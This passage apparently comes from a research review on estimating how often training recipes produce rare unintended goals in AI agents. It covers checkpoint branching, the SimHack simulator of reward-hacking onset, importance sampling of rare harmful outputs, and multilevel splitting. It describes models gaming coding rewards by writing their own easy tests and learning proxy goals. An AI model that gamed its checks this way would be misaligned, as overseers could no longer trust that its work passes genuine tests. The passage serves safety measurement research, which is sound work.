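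Even a regular trend is hard to extrapolate when the goal is rare. Suppose a team trains 500 models at each of three sizes (10, 32 and 100 million parameters) and finds the unintended goal in 20, 10 and 5 of them, respectively. The rate halves each time model size roughly triples. Extending this trend to 100 billion parameters gives a rate of 0.016%, with a 95% interval from about 0.0005% to 0.5%. This interval is valid only if the rate keeps halving in the same way over a thousandfold increase in size, which is the most doubtful assumption in the forecast.

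A useful forecast would need cases of the unintended goal at several model sizes, a test that works equally well at each size, and a fixed rule for scaling up the data and training time. If no cases appear at any of the small sizes, there is no trend to extrapolate. The team should also exclude the largest model it can train from the fit and use it to check the forecast.

### Repeating only the end of training

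Partial retraining keeps most of a trained network and repeats the rest of the training, as Zhao and colleagues did when they reset the top of the Qwen2.5 models and continued training. This leaves out the randomness from the original initial weights, the order of the pretraining text and the hardware's rounding during pretraining. It also changes the recipe, since ordinary training never puts a random top layer on a trained network. The method is a good substitute for full runs only if the randomness after the reset affects the goal in the same way as the randomness it replaces. Chang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because the pretraining run had a large effect on where their models' safety training failed.

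A team could also save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the network partway through training, and branch from it by continuing training several times with new random choices. Branching doesn't disturb the network, provided the team also restores the training algorithm's internal state. If the checkpoint comes 90% of the way through training, 20 branches take as much compute as two full runs.

Branches from one checkpoint have the same weakness as runs that share a pretrained model. If none of 59 branches has the rare goal, the 5% upper bound applies to further branches from that checkpoint, not to the recipe.

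Branching is better suited to finding out when a run acquired its goal. Suppose a team saved checkpoints from a run that produced an agent with the rare goal, and it continues training from each one 20 times. If the goal appears in one of the 20 branches started at 10% of training, ten of those started at 50%, and all of those started at 90%, then most of the outcome was settled between 10% and 90%. Branching after 90% would only reproduce the same goal. Earlier branches would vary more but take more compute.

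### Simulating runs of a new recipe

Reward hacking can start in a few of a model's answers and spread until it dominates training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast when this will happen under a new recipe without running it. They trained models on 992 programming problems. The prompts mentioned a function that would test the solution but did not show that function, so a model could write its own easy test and collect the full reward. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

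The SimHack simulator stores the probabilities that the model's answer to each problem will be correct, a hack or something else, instead of modeling the network's weights. At each step, it samples answers from these probabilities and then updates the probabilities for every problem, because rewarding a hack on one problem can encourage hacks on others. The sizes of these effects come from a few real reference runs. Repeating the simulation many times gives a distribution of when hacking begins.

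The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast the results of eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. These recipes varied the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Each recipe was also run ten times for real. The researchers repeatedly set aside five runs of each recipe for checking and used the other five as a rival forecast.

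| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between forecast and real onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onsets (lower is better) | 7.9% | 8.3% |

A simulator can beat real runs of the recipe because the median of five runs is noisy, while SimHack learns from every step of its reference runs. Both methods look more accurate than they were because each had an error of exactly zero on one recipe with a low learning rate, presumably because its runs never reached the onset and the researchers then recorded the final step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five-run median.

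SimHack saves a lot of compute if a developer wants to compare many recipes. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. SimHack also requires measuring how the larger model behaves before training. For this, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each problem. That came to about a million answers, as many as 17 average runs in their dataset generate. They had to do this only once because all eight recipes start from the same model.

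The researchers also used SimHack to help choose four problem orders meant to delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. This is good evidence that a simulator can help a developer choose between recipes.

It is much weaker evidence that a simulator could estimate the rate of a rare goal, because the study forecasts when hacking takes over, not what share of runs learn such a goal. The lowest percentile it tests is the 20th, where SimHack was barely better than five real runs. Ten real runs per recipe are also too few to check a forecast about one run in 100. A team could easily simulate 100,000 runs, but the estimated rate would depend mostly on the simulator's assumptions.

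Hacking is visible during training, so each reference run provides thousands of labelled answers, but a proxy goal may not show until training ends, which leaves nothing to label. If 1% of runs learn such a goal, there is a 90% chance that none of ten reference runs will have it. A simulator for rare goals would therefore need enough reference runs to include some cases, and regular tests on situations where the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different behaviour.

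### Rare events in a single model

Statisticians have methods for estimating probabilities far too small for direct counting. One is importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a language model produces a certain token on one input in a million. A researcher could draw inputs from a distribution in which the triggering inputs are 10,000 times as common, so that about one sample in 100 produces the token. Counting each of these as 1/10,000 of a case gives an estimate of 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million.

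In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens that the models produced on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

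Importance sampling did best overall, but it has to find inputs that trigger the event, which can be infeasible. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random.

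Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need a triggering input. One method records the network's internal activity on many inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 records into over four billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

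These comparisons are a little generous because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, and nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, so an estimate of zero may mean only that the search failed. The recombination method tended to give estimates that were too high.

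Importance sampling can work well on larger models too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting needs.

Another approach extrapolates from the most extreme cases in a small sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer to each of many queries. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in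 queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the share within a factor of ten fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If these last two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the sample, and they tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

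All of these methods estimate how often one fixed model behaves badly across inputs or repeated answers. They could help test an agent, but even a perfect estimate for one agent comes from only one run of the recipe.

Applying importance sampling to training runs would be much harder. A team could in principle draw the initial weights from a different distribution and correct for the change, because it knows the original distribution. But if it shifts each of a million weights by one-hundredth of a standard deviation, the logarithm of the correction factor has a standard deviation of 10. A change of one standard deviation therefore multiplies or divides the factor by about 22,000, and a handful of runs would dominate the estimate. The team would also need to know which shift makes the rare goal more likely. It could instead deliberately train agents to have the goal, but that changes the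 recipe, and there is no obvious way to calculate the correction.

Extrapolation requires a score that shows how close each run came to the rare goal, because yes-or-no labels have no tail to extend. It also requires rare runs to be extreme versions of ordinary ones. But Zhao and colleagues' runs often formed separate groups, and the spread within one group is weak evidence of how many runs belong to another.

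### Splitting training into stages

Multilevel splitting is probably the most promising way to adapt these methods to training. It breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common steps and multiplies their probabilities. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) traces the idea to 1951 and applies it to a neural network's inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often randomly generated prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations.

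For training runs, splitting would combine branching with an early signal, meaning a score that indicates during training how likely a run is to end with the rare goal. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Start 100 runs with different seeds and train them for a quarter of the usual time.
2. Keep the ten runs with the highest signal and make ten copies of each.
3. Train the 100 copies for another quarter, with new random choices for each copy, and again keep and copy the top ten.
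4. Do this once more, then train the last 100 copies to the end and count the agents with the goal.

If 30 of the final 100 agents have the goal, the estimated rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

The procedure uses as much compute as 100 full runs, because the team trains 100 networks during each quarter of the run. At this rate, direct counting would need about 10,000 runs to produce three cases on average.

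The calculation assumes that runs heading for the rare goal have a high signal at every stage. If the procedure keeps only half of these runs at each of three stages, it ends up with one in eight of them, and the estimate is about an eighth of the true rate. A team can check for this by also continuing a random sample of the runs it would have discarded and giving each of these more weight in the final count. If many of them have the goal, the signal is poor.

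A good signal may be hard to find. Training loss probably wouldn't work, because in Zhao and colleagues' language models it varied smoothly across seeds even though the runs fell into separate groups on the task. A pass-or-fail test could distinguish runs too late. In Vakalis's experiment, no model had passed by a quarter of the way through training. Early behaviour can also mislead. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher rate of hacking before training could take longer to reach the onset. But they compared different starting models, and a signal for splitting only has to distinguish runs of the same recipe.

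The method also requires enough randomness in training after each split for the copies to diverge. If the initial weights determine an agent's goal, all ten copies of a run will end up with the same goal, and the method saves compute only by abandoning unpromising runs early. Even when the copies differ, most of the final 100 agents may descend from one or two of the original runs, so the 30 cases are far from independent. The team would need to repeat the whole procedure from new seeds to see how much the estimate varies. Ten repetitions would use as much compute as 1,000 full runs, which is still a tenth of what direct counting would need in this example.

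No published study seems to have used splitting to estimate how often a training recipe produces a particular goal. The closest work has different aims. *Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling* (Mair, Rose and Garrahan, 2022) uses techniques for studying rare paths in physical systems to train groups of networks that make predictions together. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) develops a mathematical theory of a common training algorithm, in which the chance of straying far from its typical paths is exponentially small. This could help explain why some outcomes are rare, but it doesn't give the rate at which training produces any particular goal.

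The simplified maze would be a good place to test splitting because direct counting is feasible there. The agents already have a suitable score, the share of levels in which they reach the white gem before the yellow line. Ten repetitions of splitting with 100 agents each would take about 670 GPU-hours, and a direct count of 1,533 agents would take about 1,000. If the two estimates agreed, splitting would be worth trying on recipes for which a direct count would take too much compute, although the team would still need a new score for each goal.
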